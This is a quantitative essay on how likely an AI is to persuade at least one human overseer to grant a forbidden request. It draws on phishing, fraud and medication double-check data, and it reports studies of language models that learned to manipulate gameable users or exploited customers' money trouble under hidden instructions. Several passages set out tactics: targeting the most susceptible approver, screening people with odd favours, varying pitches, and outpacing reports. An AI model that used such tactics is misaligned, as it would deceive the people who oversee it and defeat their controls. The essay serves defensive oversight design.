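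This increase doesn't affect the chance of a first breach, because it begins only after the person has complied. It adds later breaches by the same person, which may matter a lot if each one gives the AI more access. It also affects the 50-email estimate, which is based on a beta distribution and the assumption that all the surplus repeat clicking comes from lasting differences between people. If everyone had instead started with the same chance of clicking and earlier clicks had caused the whole surplus, that chance would have been 4.7%, and 91% of the staff would have clicked at least once after 50 emails. The true share is probably between 74% and 91% if each person's chance of clicking otherwise stays constant, and lower if people learn from the attempts they resist.

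Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence against a lasting habit of compliance. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, they gave participants another £1 and asked how much of it they would donate. Those who had talked to the AI gave 1.4 pence more than those who had talked to a canvasser, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Neither group's original conversation had a detectable effect on the new decision.

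This result concerns real actions, but it is a weak test of whether saying yes once makes a person more likely to say yes again. The AI had persuaded about six more people in every hundred to donate than the canvassers had. If having donated made each of those six give 20 pence more the second time, the average donation would have risen by 1.2 pence, which the follow-up was too small to detect. The two requests were also four and a half months apart, whereas an overseer may hear from an AI every day.

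Complying with a request that breaks no rule could make an overseer more likely to commit a first breach later. In the charity experiment, participants rated the AI 12.6 points higher than the canvassers on commitment escalation, which means moving a person from small commitments to larger ones. They rated it higher on all seven tactics in the questionnaire, so the score may partly reflect a general feeling of having been persuaded. But an AI agent could easily attempt a gradual approach, because asking for small permissions is a normal part of its work.

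Suppose an overseer has a 2% chance of granting a forbidden request from an AI that has asked for nothing before. Suppose also that half of overseers would grant a harmless favour first, and that doing so raises their chance of granting the forbidden request by as much as an earlier phishing click raises the chance of another. The average chance would rise from 2% to 2.7% on Hydari and colleagues' lower estimate and to about 5.6% on the higher one. The effect may be smaller for overseers because they know a harmless favour differs from a breach, whereas someone who clicks on two phishing emails makes the same mistake twice. If the effect does occur, the organisation's records of forbidden requests would include the final request but not the favour that preceded it.

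## How staff size and the choice of target change the risk

Differences in how easily people are persuaded lower an AI's chance of success when it keeps approaching one randomly chosen person. They can leave that chance unchanged or raise it slightly when the AI approaches each of many people once. They raise it a great deal when the AI has only a few attempts and can choose whom to approach.

### When the average is enough

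Suppose an organisation draws n overseers at random from a large population and the AI makes one attempt on each, with no answer affecting another. Their compliance probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, and the population average is p̄. Writing E for the average over all the staffs the organisation might have drawn,

chance that everyone refuses = E[(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)]

= E[1 − p₁] × E[1 − p₂] × … × E[1 − pₙ] = (1 − p̄)^n

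The second line follows because the draws are independent, so the average of the product is the product of the averages. The chance of at least one breach is therefore 1 − (1 − p̄)^n, no matter how unevenly compliance probability varies across the population.

If an attacker tries each member of a randomly chosen staff once, the chance of a breach depends only on the size of the staff and the population's average compliance rate, even though a large staff is more likely to include somebody very susceptible. Suppose that 2% of a population would comply half the time and the rest never would, so the average is 1%. A staff of 100 has two susceptible people on average, but about 13% of such staffs have none and 27% have only one. The chance of a breach is zero with no susceptible people, 50% with one, 75% with two and 88% with three. Weighting each case by how often it occurs gives 63%, the same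 as for 100 people who each have a 1% chance of complying.

The average is therefore the right figure for anyone who knows nothing about the particular staff, such as a regulator writing one rule for hundreds of firms. Researchers can also estimate it with an experiment of ordinary size. If 10 of 1,000 people complied with a forbidden request, the true average would probably be between 0.5% and 1.8%, which puts the risk that at least one of 100 overseers complies between about 39% and 84%. That range is wide, but researchers could learn almost nothing from the same result about the tail of the distribution, where the most susceptible people are.

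### A staff with a known average

An organisation that has tested its own staff may know their average compliance probability. For a given average, the risk is higher when the probability varies more between overseers. Each staff in the table has 100 overseers with an average compliance probability of 1%.

| Who might comply | Chance of at least one breach |
|---|---|
| 100 people, 1% each | 63.4% |
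| 10 people, 10% each | 65.1% |
| 5 people, 20% each | 67.2% |
| 2 people, 50% each | 75% |
| 1 person, 100% | 100% |

For a given average chance of being persuaded, everyone is most likely to refuse when all overseers are equally susceptible, so differences between them raise the risk. Two overseers with a 1% chance each both refuse 98.01% of the time. If one has a 2% chance and the other has none, both refuse 98% of the time. The effect on the risk stays small until one overseer's probability is large.

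When each person's probability of complying is small, variation among staff multiplies the chance that everyone refuses by about e^(−nσ²/2), where n is the number of staff and σ is the standard deviation of their compliance probabilities. For a team of ten with the 5.7% average from the phishing experiment by Lain and colleagues, the chance of at least one click is 44% if everyone is alike and about 45% if they vary as much as the fitted curve implies, so ignoring the variation would underestimate the risk by about one percentage point.

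The two results are consistent because a randomly drawn staff's average can be above or below the population's, and this variation lowers the overall risk by exactly as much as the spread within each staff raises it.

### The highest compliance probability on the staff

If the AI makes a single attempt and can choose its target perfectly, the chance of a breach is the compliance probability of the most susceptible staff member. That probability tends to rise with staff size, even when the average doesn't.

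Suppose a share F(x) of the population has a compliance probability below x. The chance that all n overseers are below x is F(x)^n, so the median of the highest probability among them is the x at which F(x)^n equals one half. For 100 overseers, F(x) must be 0.5^(1/100), or 99.3%, so the median is the level that about 0.7% of people exceed. On the beta distribution fitted to the clicks at the company Lain and colleagues studied, that level is 27%. The highest probability still varies considerably by chance, and would be between 21% and 36% for about 80% of staffs of 100.

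The table also shows the two simpler models described earlier. One divides employees into two groups, and the other, which fits somewhat worse, assumes that many employees never click.

| Overseers | One person at random | Highest, beta distribution | Highest, two groups | Highest, some never click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.7% | 15% | 17% | 10% |
| 100 | 5.7% | 27% | 17% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 5.7% | 37% | 17% | 10% |

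Under the beta distribution, the click probability of the most susceptible employee keeps rising as the staff grows. Under the other two models, it stops rising almost immediately, because nobody's probability exceeds 17% in one and 10% in the other. The claim that the risk from the most susceptible overseer keeps growing with staff size therefore depends on the upper tail of the distribution, which the experiment barely measured. The beta distribution predicts that about three of the 14,733 employees would click on six or more of the eight emails, and the two-group model predicts about one. Lain and colleagues report one person who fell for six, which is compatible with both predictions.

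The experiment by Ho and colleagues at UC San Diego Health offers slightly better evidence of a long tail, because one employee failed all eight tests. If all 19,789 employees had had a 20% chance of failing each test, there would have been only about a 5% chance that anyone failed all eight. Unless the employee who did so was clicking on purpose, someone's probability was therefore very likely above 20%. The beta distribution fitted to this workforce has an average of about 12%. Under that distribution, the highest probability in a group has a median of 26% for 10 people, 39% for 100 and 49% for 1,000.

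The 27% for the first company may also be too high for overseers who all work under the same conditions. Some of the spread at that company exists because only two-thirds of the staff saw warnings on the emails. Removing that part lowers the figure for 100 people to about 22%.

These numbers apply only to people who can grant the request. If only three people can, the median highest probability is about 9%.

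Choosing whom to target matters when the AI can make only a few attempts, either because it can reach few people or because colleagues would report it. Under the beta distribution, one attempt on the most susceptible of 100 people is about as likely to succeed as five or six attempts on people picked at random. An AI that could approach all 100 would have a 99.7% chance of at least one success and wouldn't need to choose.

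### How a persuader could find that person

Fraudsters face the same problem when choosing targets. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, treats this choice as a sorting task. Only a few people would pay if approached, and the fraudster can't see which ones. Each success brings a gain G and each failure costs C. The fraudster scores each person on whatever is visible and approaches those whose score is high enough.

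In this model, approaching everyone is profitable only if the share of people who would pay is above C/(G + C), where G is the gain from a success and C is the cost of a failure. If 1% would pay, G must be more than 99 times C. When failures are free, as in Herley's example of spam, the fraudster should approach everybody. When failures are expensive and victims are rare, the fraudster must be very selective and will leave most potential victims alone.

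In Herley's example, the score ranks a random victim above a random non-victim 90% of the time, and a success earns nine times what a failure costs. If 10% of people would pay, the fraudster profits most by approaching about 25% of the population, which reaches 82% of the potential victims. If only 1% would pay, the fraudster does best by approaching 1.6% of the population, which reaches 34% of the potential victims. A tenfold drop in potential victims therefore cuts the number the fraudster catches about 24-fold.

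Many scam emails may be absurd because a ridiculous story puts off people who would have become suspicious later, so the replies come mostly from the most credulous. This helps the fraudster because sending the first email costs almost nothing, but corresponding with everyone who replies takes a lot of work. In a collection that Herley examined, 51% of the emails mentioned Nigeria and another 34% named a different West African country, although this kind of scam is notorious. The explanation fits the emails, but Herley didn't test whether fraudsters choose their wording for this reason or just copy one another.

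An AI could filter overseers in a similar way by asking for small favours. Suppose that two in 100 overseers are highly susceptible. If 80% of susceptible people and 10% of the others agree to an ordinary-looking favour, only about 14% of those who agree will be susceptible. If 40% of susceptible people and 0.5% of the others agree to an odder favour, about 62% of those who agree will be susceptible. Fewer susceptible people agree to the odder favour, but the number of others who agree falls much more sharply.

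A refusal can expose an AI, and exposure may set it back badly. This gives it a reason not to approach everybody, as Herley's model would otherwise imply, since writing to one more person takes almost no effort. If an exposed attempt set the AI back by a quarter of what a breach would gain it, only people with a compliance probability above 20% would be worth approaching. Under the beta distribution, about 3% of people are above that level, so a staff of ten would have a one in four chance of including at least one of them, and a staff of 100 would have a 95% chance. Under the two-group model, nobody would be worth approaching, however large the staff.

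The main obstacle to choosing targets well is a lack of information. Herley points out that learning to recognise victims requires many examples, which are hard to collect because victims are rare. The 90% accuracy in his example is also far better than researchers have managed with survey data. Xu and colleagues' model for predicting which households would lose money to fraud reached only 57.7%. If victims are rare and scores follow bell curves, as in Herley's example, the 1% of people with the highest scores would include victims at about 30 times the usual rate with 90% accuracy, but at only twice the usual rate with 57.7%.

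Past behaviour is more useful than background facts for finding a susceptible target. Suppose an AI could read the results of eight phishing tests for each of 100 employees and approached the one with the most clicks. On the fitted curve, that person would have about a 19% chance of clicking on the next email, compared with 5.7% for a random colleague and about 27% for the person who is actually most susceptible. An organisation that keeps such records has a good reason to prevent its AI systems from accessing them.

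Knowing an employee's job may help an AI even more. In the earlier example of ten phishing emails, each suited to a different tenth of the staff, an AI could use the staff directory to choose the right email and have a 50% chance of fooling any employee, without knowing who was gullible. Real jobs don't match messages this neatly, but NIST's fake invoice did catch people who handled payments.

### Models that learned whom to exploit

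Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) were the first to show clearly, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, that a language model could learn to single out a small, exploitable minority. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, to win approval from simulated users. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist to users tempted by things like drugs or theft. Most of them rewarded sensible advice, but a minority, labeled "gameable" in the paper, rewarded the model for encouraging them to give in.

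Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour among them while still giving the others appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between this model and the original. These tests measure a model's general behaviour, so they can easily miss behaviour that appears with one user in 50.

Telling these users apart was easier than finding a susceptible overseer would be. Background notes in the prompt implied that the gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the therapist, and that the others were independent. Williams and colleagues report that the result held when the notes didn't describe anyone as gullible, but the two groups still had different backgrounds. Another language model played the users, and the model being tested was trained to get good ratings, not to obtain a forbidden permission.

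The closest later replication only partly supports the result. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens trained 11 models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on three adapted versions of the original settings (*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, 2026). Half the simulated users were gameable, so the experiment didn't test whether models can find a rare minority. In the therapy setting, larger models exploited gameable users less (rank correlation −0.84). In the other two settings, where users asked for advice about risky behaviour or discussed politics, larger models exploited them more (0.81 and 0.72).

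To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the risky-advice setting step by step until it resembled the therapy one. Two differences mattered most. Larger models were more cautious when the prompt cast them as therapists, and they were better at exploiting users whose vulnerability showed only in their writing style, such as an approval-seeking tone. Models would have to infer whether a real overseer is gullible, so the settings that required this inference are more relevant. All 11 models are small and old by current standards, so the pattern may not hold for the strongest systems.

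The two papers also used different training methods, which may help explain how a model can learn from rare cases. According to Eshuijs and colleagues, the original method collected 160 conversations per round and trained on only the ten highest-rated and the ten lowest-rated. If 2% of users are gameable, about three of the 160 conversations would involve one, and a delighted response from any of these users could easily put that conversation in the top ten. The newer method compares several answers to the same user, so a model is less likely to learn a harmful tactic that it rarely tries.

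This partly avoids Herley's problem. An AI in an office with two highly susceptible overseers would have almost no chance to learn the signs of susceptibility from experience there, but it might already have learned them from a much larger number of users during training. Developers do train on real users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training on "love" reactions to messages from Meta's chatbot, combined with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. About one message in 1,000 received a "love" reaction.

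Training on a biased minority of users can also affect how a model treats everybody. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an assistant trained on its own conversations with simulated users became less honest on general tests when only 10% of those users were biased. A test of average behaviour could detect that sort of damage, but would probably miss a model that misbehaved only with its targets.

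Some models also adapt their arguments to a person's weaknesses without any special training. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a hidden instruction to steer customers towards an option the model would not otherwise have recommended. Each customer's message came in two versions that differed by one sentence, which might describe money as very tight in one version and not an issue in the other. Twelve of the models used customers' distress or money trouble as a reason to take the option. The newest Gemini model tested used the customer's circumstances this way 21.6 percentage points more often when the customer was short of money than when money was no issue, after adjusting for how it behaved without the instruction.

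Two OpenAI models behaved differently. GPT-6.1-sol almost never pushed the hidden goal. GPT-5.4-mini sometimes did, but it was less likely to use a customer's money trouble as leverage than a customer's having no money trouble. When asked to sell a seat selection, it advised a customer who was short of money not to pay for one.

Jiang and colleagues measured what the models wrote, not whether anyone followed the advice, and the models didn't choose which customers to talk to. However, the open-weight models used a customer's stated knowledge as leverage slightly more often than a customer's stated ignorance, so an overseer's expertise may give an AI something to appeal to.

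An organisation could make it harder for an AI to target the most susceptible approver by sending each of the AI's requests to a randomly chosen approver and hiding that person's identity from the AI. The AI would then be in a similar position to a model in training, which Williams and colleagues note usually knows nothing about the paid annotators who rate its answers, so it can only learn tactics that work on annotators on average. If 100 people shared the work and their susceptibility followed the phishing curve, the chance that a single request succeeded would fall from about 27% with perfect targeting to 5.7%. The safeguard would work only if the AI had no other way to contact the approvers.

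### One pitch for the whole staff

The calculations for approaching many people assume that overseers answer independently, which is doubtful when they all hear the same argument. Suppose a pitch has a 50% chance of being good. If it is good, each overseer has a 10% chance of complying, and if it is bad, nobody complies. Each overseer has a 5% chance of complying overall, but their answers are correlated.

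| Overseers approached | Independent, 5% each | Same pitch to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 50% |

With 100 overseers, a good pitch is almost certain to persuade somebody, so the chance of a breach is the 50% chance that the pitch is good. Trying the pitch on 1,000 people wouldn't raise it further. The formula based on the average gives 99.4%, nearly twice the true figure.

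A shared cause, such as the quality of the pitch, can make all overseers more likely to comply at some times and less likely at others. As with repeated attempts on one person, this variation generally lowers the chance of at least one breach if the average compliance probability stays the same. When the pitch is good, most of the extra compliance comes from other overseers after the first breach has already happened.

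Phishing tests suggest that the effect could be large. At the rates measured at UC San Diego Health, an email about an Outlook password would have a 17% chance of catching at least one person in a team of ten, while one about vacation policy would have a 97% chance. If an attacker were equally likely to send either, the risk would be 57%, but calculating it from the average of the two rates would give 83%. In a talk on the same experiment, *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting*, Dameff (2025) said that whoever controls the emails controls the failure rate.

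An AI can avoid much of this limit by varying its approach. Suppose it divides the 100 overseers in the example into four groups of 25 and uses a different pitch on each group, and each pitch has an independent 50% chance of being good. The chance of at least one breach rises from 50% to 92%, although the AI still makes 100 attempts. Using ten pitches on groups of ten would raise it to 98%. An organisation that counts attempts would see no difference between these strategies. Pitches may not be fully independent, since staff who have learned to distrust the AI may reject all of them.

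Workplace culture can also be a shared cause. Suppose half of organisations are strict, with an average compliance probability of 0.1%, and half are lax, with an average of 1.9%. The overall average is 1%, but the chance of a breach among 100 overseers is 10% in a strict organisation and 85% in a lax one. For an organisation that doesn't know which kind it is, the risk is about 47%, compared with the 63% it would calculate from the overall average. The simple formula for a randomly drawn staff overstates the risk here because colleagues at the same organisation are more alike than people drawn independently from the whole population.

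Shared causes also make breaches more likely to happen together. In the example of one pitch for 100 overseers, the expected number of breaches is five, the same as if the overseers answered independently. But half the time nobody complies, and the other half about ten people do. If an organisation relies on a second person to catch the first one's mistake, that person may have heard the same convincing argument.

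## How reports and second approvals lower the risk

An employee whom an AI tries to persuade may report the attempt. The calculations for large staffs have so far left this out, so they may overstate the risk. A report can stop the AI before it reaches someone who would have agreed, and requiring a second person's approval can stop it even after someone has agreed.

### A race between compliance and reporting

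The *reporting rate*, written r, is the chance that a person the AI approaches alerts others. Suppose the AI approaches overseers one at a time. Each of them complies with probability p, reports the request with probability r, or ignores it, and the first report stops all further attempts. The AI reaches the third person only if the first two ignored it, which has a probability of (1 − p − r)². Adding up the chances for n people gives

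chance of a breach before any report = p + p(1 − p − r) + … + p(1 − p − r)^(n−1)

= p/(p + r) × [1 − (1 − p − r)^n]

As the staff grows, the part in square brackets approaches 1, so the chance of a breach approaches p/(p + r). In a large enough staff, somebody will eventually either comply or report, and p/(p + r) is the chance that compliance comes first. If p is 1% and r is 10%, that chance is 1/11, or about 9%.

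| Overseers approached | Nobody reports | Each has a 10% chance of reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.3% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 9.1% |

With reporting, the risk hardly changes once the staff is larger than about 30. It then depends only on the ratio of p to r, so doubling the reporting rate lowers the risk as much as halving everyone's compliance probability. Either change alone would reduce the 9.1% risk to 4.8%.

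The averages of p and r are enough to estimate this risk in a large staff if the AI approaches people in random order, but not if it can choose whom to approach first. In the imaginary organisation where 98 overseers always refuse and two comply half the time, the chance of a breach without reporting is 75%. If everyone has a 10% chance of reporting, that chance falls to about 9.5% when the AI works through the staff in random order. It falls only to 70% when the AI starts with the two susceptible people, because a report protects only the people the AI hasn't approached yet. Reporting therefore makes the most susceptible overseer less important when the order is random, but does very little against an AI that already knows who that person is.

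### Reporting rates in phishing tests

Lain and colleagues studied a company whose employees had a button for reporting suspicious emails. Of 117,864 simulated phishing emails, employees reported 11,035, or 9.4%, and took a dangerous action, such as typing in a password, on 4.14%. If an attacker had approached employees one at a time and the first report had ended the attack, the chance of a dangerous action before any report would have been 4.14/(4.14 + 9.4), or about 31%.

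The ratio of clicks to reports differs in other workforces. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) tested 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company. The employees clicked on phishing emails slightly more often than they reported them. At the university that Hydari and colleagues studied, clicks were more than twice as common as reports.

| Workforce and action | Complied | Reported | p/(p + r) |
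|---|---|---|---|
| Lain and colleagues, dangerous action | 4.14% | 9.4% | 31% |
| Lain and colleagues, click | 5.67% | 9.4% | 38% |
| Rozema and Davis, click | 10.4% | 9.6% | 52% |
| Hydari and colleagues, password submitted | 2.99% | 5.62% | 35% |
| Hydari and colleagues, click | 12.47% | 5.62% | 69% |

These figures are approximate because some people both take a dangerous action and report the email. Among the half of staff in Lain and colleagues' study who saw no training page, 6% of those who took a dangerous action reported the email immediately afterwards. Such reports come too late to prevent the breach but may limit the damage.

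Reporting rates also varied widely between jobs within the company. Office workers who used computers all day reported 22% of the simulated emails, while people who mostly used one specialised program reported 7.6%. If both groups had taken dangerous actions at the company's average rate, their risks would be 16% and 35%. The real gap in risk was probably wider, because the people who used one program also fell for more of the emails.

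Reporting is even more concentrated in particular people than clicking is. Hydari and colleagues found that people who had reported one email reported the next 42.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for people who had not. For clicks, the gap was only about 11 percentage points. Lain and colleagues' counts show the same thing. If everyone had been equally likely to report, about 54% of the staff would have reported at least one of the eight simulated emails, but only 29% reported any email, real or simulated.

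This concentration matters a lot if the AI keeps returning to the same person, but little if it moves between people at random, since it will then soon meet somebody who reports. Suppose a tenth of overseers always report, while the rest never report and comply with 1% of attempts. An AI that makes up to 100 attempts on one randomly chosen overseer would have about a 57% chance of success. If every overseer instead had a 10% chance of reporting each attempt, the AI would have a 9% chance.

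The reporting rate for an AI's requests could also be much lower than for phishing. An employee who recognises a phishing email knows that someone is attacking the company, but an overseer who turns down an AI's request for more access may see nothing unusual in it and so have no reason to report it. If r were 1% instead of 10%, the risk for 100 overseers would be 43%, which is much closer to the 63% with no reporting.

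### How quickly a report has to work

The formula assumes that a report takes effect before the AI approaches anyone else. If p is 1%, r is 10% and the AI approaches ten more people before anyone acts on the first report, the chance of a breach in a large staff rises from 9% to 18%. If it approaches 50 more people instead of ten, the chance is 45%. An AI can send messages far faster than a security team can read them, so the delay in acting on a report may matter as much as the reporting rate.

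A mass email is the extreme case, because everyone receives it before anyone can report it. Lain and colleagues found that about 10% of the reports of their simulated emails arrived within five minutes of the email, 20% within 15 minutes and 30–40% within half an hour.

Lain and colleagues estimate that if a phishing campaign targeted 100 employees, between 8 and 25 would report it, and at least one report would very probably arrive within five minutes. That is optimistic for a typical email, because at the average reporting rate the chance of a report is about 61% within five minutes and 96% within half an hour. They also sent their emails at random times, so they couldn't directly measure how quickly employees report a mass campaign, in which colleagues might warn each other.

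Even a very fast response would often be too late. If employees took dangerous actions as quickly as they report, and the IT department deleted every copy of an email exactly five minutes after it arrived, there would be a 34% chance that at least one of 100 recipients had already taken a dangerous action. With 1,000 recipients, the chance would be 98%. A larger staff means more early reports, but also more people who act before the email is deleted, so the risk from a mass email keeps rising with staff size.

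Rozema and Davis measured how often an organisation's first report of a phishing email came before the first click, which they call "inoculation". In their abstract, they give a rate of 36–55% of cases. In their detailed results, the rate is 52.9% for the 17 email templates that drew both clicks and reports, and ranges from 28.6% to 75% across the training groups. With so few templates, the differences between the groups could easily be due to chance.

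If people click and report equally quickly, the first response to a mass email should be a report with probability r/(p + r), where r is the chance that a person reports the email and p is the chance that they click. For Rozema and Davis's company that is 48%, close to the 52.9% they found, or 9 of 17 email templates reported before anyone clicked. With so few templates, though, chance could have produced anything from about four to twelve. Some of the clicks may also have come from security software that opens links automatically, which would make the staff look slower to report than they were.

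Inoculation gives an organisation a chance to act. When the first report came before the first click, it was typically about half an hour earlier. Rozema and Davis suggest that organisations would need an automated response to use that time.

Automation also helps with false alarms. Over 15 months, the company in Lain and colleagues' study received 7,191 reports of emails that were not part of the experiment. About half of those emails were harmless and a third were spam. An automatic filter sorted most of them, leaving the IT department with about 1.5 a day. Reports didn't slow during the experiment, so employees apparently didn't tire of reporting. An organisation that wanted its overseers to report suspicious AI requests would need a similar way to sort the reports, which would be harder to build because an improper request for access can look like a proper one.

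### Witnesses whom the AI has not approached

Someone who isn't a target can also raise the alarm. In the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 test, the outsider who warned the software maintainer about the AI agent was a student, according to SC Media. The institute concluded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

Making requests visible to colleagues could therefore reduce the risk considerably. Suppose five colleagues see each request, and each has a 10% chance of reporting it before the overseer's decision takes effect. The chance of a breach in a large staff would fall from 9% to about 1.2%. In practice, each colleague would probably be less likely to report, because people who know that others are watching may leave the reporting to them.

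### When two people must agree

A *second approval* rule requires two people to consent to an action. The most susceptible overseer then cannot cause a breach alone, and the risk depends heavily on the second most susceptible. The table uses the same staffs of 100 overseers as before, with an average compliance probability of 1%. It assumes that each person faces one attempt and that nobody's answer affects anyone else's.

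| Who might comply | One approval, most susceptible person | Two approvals, most susceptible pair | Two approvals, everyone approached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people, 1% each | 1% | 0.01% | 26% |
| 10 people, 10% each | 10% | 1% | 26% |
| 5 people, 20% each | 20% | 4% | 26% |
| 2 people, 50% each | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 1 person, 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The rule works best when the danger comes from one extremely susceptible person. In the last row, requiring a second approval changes a breach from certain to impossible. The rule works less well when a persuader can approach the whole staff and combine any two approvals, because a staff of 100 will quite often include two people who would approve.

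The phishing data suggest a less extreme case. In the beta distribution fitted to clicks at the company Lain and colleagues studied, the most susceptible of 100 people typically has a compliance probability of 27%, and the next most susceptible has about 23%. Requiring both to agree would cut the chance that one request succeeds from 27% to about 6%. If the organisation picked the second approver at random, the chance would be about 1.5%, because the average compliance probability is 5.7%.

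### When the second person trusts the first

Multiplying the two probabilities is correct only if the second person judges the request independently. Suppose instead that the second person simply goes along with the first in a share t of cases and judges independently in the rest. If both have the same compliance probability,

chance that both agree = p × [t + (1 − t)p]

When p is small, even a little trust in the first person's decision makes it much more likely that both people agree. If p is 1%, two people deciding independently both agree to one request in 10,000. If the second person defers to the first in one case in 20, they both agree about six times as often.

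Nuclear engineers have worked with this problem for decades, because an operator's mistake can make a colleague's mistake more likely. Yang and Park's *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* describes a standard method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which uses five levels of dependence between one human action and the next. Its equations have the same form as the one above, with a fixed value of t for each level. The table applies them to overseers with a compliance probability of 1%. The last column covers the case where 100 different pairs each receive one request and nobody reports it.

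| Dependence | Share of cases in which the second person defers | Both agree to one request | At least one breach in 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.01% | 1% |
| Low | 1 in 20 | 0.06% | 6% |
| Moderate | 1 in 7 | 0.15% | 14% |
| High | 1 in 2 | 0.5% | 40% |
| Complete | Always | 1% | 63% |

The nuclear method deals with mistakes, such as two operators misreading a dial, which may happen for unrelated reasons. Persuasion could create more dependence than shared working conditions do, because two approvers may receive the same argument from the same AI. In the earlier example, where a pitch had a 50% chance of being good and each overseer had a 5% chance of complying, two overseers would both comply 0.5% of the time even if they never spoke to each other. That is twice the rate for independent decisions.

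### Second checks in hospitals and banks

Hospitals provide the most evidence on how two-person rules work in practice, because many require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them to a patient. Westbrook, Li and Raban (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, report observations of 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of those doses. Nurses completed some sort of double-check for more than 93% of these, but only 36 checks (1.0%) were independent. In 92.5% of cases the check was "primed", meaning the first nurse had shared information that could influence the second.

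Where the rules required double-checking, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the difference was not statistically significant, with an uncertainty range from 35% lower to 21% higher. Where nurses chose to double-check without having to, the odds were a statistically significant 29% lower. Nurses who ask for a check voluntarily may be more careful, but they may also be more likely to want a real answer from the colleague they ask. Since only 36 of the required checks were independent, the study provides good evidence that primed checks achieve little, but almost no evidence about independent ones.

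An older comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with single-checking and 2.12 with double-checking, a reduction of 29%. If the first nurse made errors at the same rate in both cases, the second nurse let about 71% of them through, which would put dependence between THERP's high and complete levels. The second nurse may have caught a larger share of the errors present at the check, because some errors happen afterward.

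The review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* found insufficient evidence of a benefit from double-checking. Only three of its 13 studies were of good quality, and one of those three linked double-checking to fewer errors. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices accepts that good studies are scarce, but argues in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* that hospitals should still use independent double-checks judiciously. That seems right, because few of the checks in these studies are known to have been independent.

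Checks lose their independence for ordinary reasons. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes junior nurses who hesitate to question a senior colleague, and pairs in which each nurse leaves the responsibility to the other. Interruptions and heavy workloads also lead nurses to skip checks. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, the second signature was "performative at best". Some nurses there saw no point in rechecking a familiar dose that had been right for several shifts. An engineer who has approved an AI's routine requests all week could easily see no point in checking the next one.

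A stricter rule doesn't help if nobody has time to follow it. Zhao and colleagues describe a neonatal unit in Malaysia that retrained its nurses and introduced a standard procedure. The share of drug calculations that a second nurse checked then fell from 79% to 5%, mainly because nurses couldn't find a free colleague or didn't want to interrupt one. An American children's hospital, however, raised two-person checks of its infusion pumps from 0% to 90% by building the check into its existing routine and giving staff regular feedback. The checks caught four programming errors before any patient received the drug.

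Banks use second approvals too, and these can fail even when the mistake is enormous. In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Fortune (2025) reported that a payments employee and a second official assigned to check the transaction both missed the error. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's balances 90 minutes after the payment was posted, and the bank reversed the payment several hours later. According to Fortune, no money left the bank, which said it could not actually have executed a payment of that size.

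One spectacular failure can't show how often second approvals fail, because nobody reports the thousands of errors they catch. It does show the value of a later check by somebody who isn't relying on the first two people. But a later check is useful only if the organisation can undo the action. For example, it can withdraw an AI's access to a database but can't recover data the AI has already copied elsewhere.

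Zhao and colleagues recommend that the second nurse compare the medicine with the original order before hearing what the first nurse concluded. Under an equivalent rule for overseers, the second approver would compare the AI's request with the written policy before seeing the first approver's decision. This should work better for requests that plainly break a rule than for ones that call for judgement, where the second approver may have little information except the AI's own explanation.

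Second approvers can also report a request. Suppose again that p is 1% and r is 10% in a large staff, and that the AI asks a second person only after the first agrees. If the second person judges independently, the chance of a breach before any report falls from 9% to about 0.1%. If half the time the second person goes along with the first, the chance falls only to about 5%.

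## How the most susceptible overseers could be measured

The rates used so far describe people who received phishing emails, answered quizzes or lost money to fraudsters. Nobody seems to have published similar figures for the people who decide what AI systems may do, so the share of these overseers who are highly susceptible is still largely a guess. Some evidence about overseers does exist, and an organisation could collect much better evidence without waiting for a breach.

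### What is known about overseers

The most direct evidence comes from Claude Code, an Anthropic programming tool that asks its user for permission before it runs certain commands. A user who answers these prompts is acting as an overseer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of them. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But Anthropic also tested how people respond to dangerous commands. According to Hyrax, a software vendor that wrote about the test, participants caught only 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), blocking about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

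For requests like these, the average alone shows that the risk is high. If a typical person lets 86% of dangerous commands through, an AI doesn't need to find an unusually susceptible one. However, the low catch rate probably reflects inattention more than persuasion. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they evidently read some requests carefully. An overseer would probably think harder about a request that plainly breaks a security rule than about the fifty-first prompt of the day.

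Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. They used Claude in about 60% of their work, but more than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. Some worried about a "paradox of supervision", in which checking Claude's code requires the same skills that people lose by letting Claude write it. The survey was mainly about productivity and wasn't anonymous, so it can't show how many of these people would grant a forbidden request.

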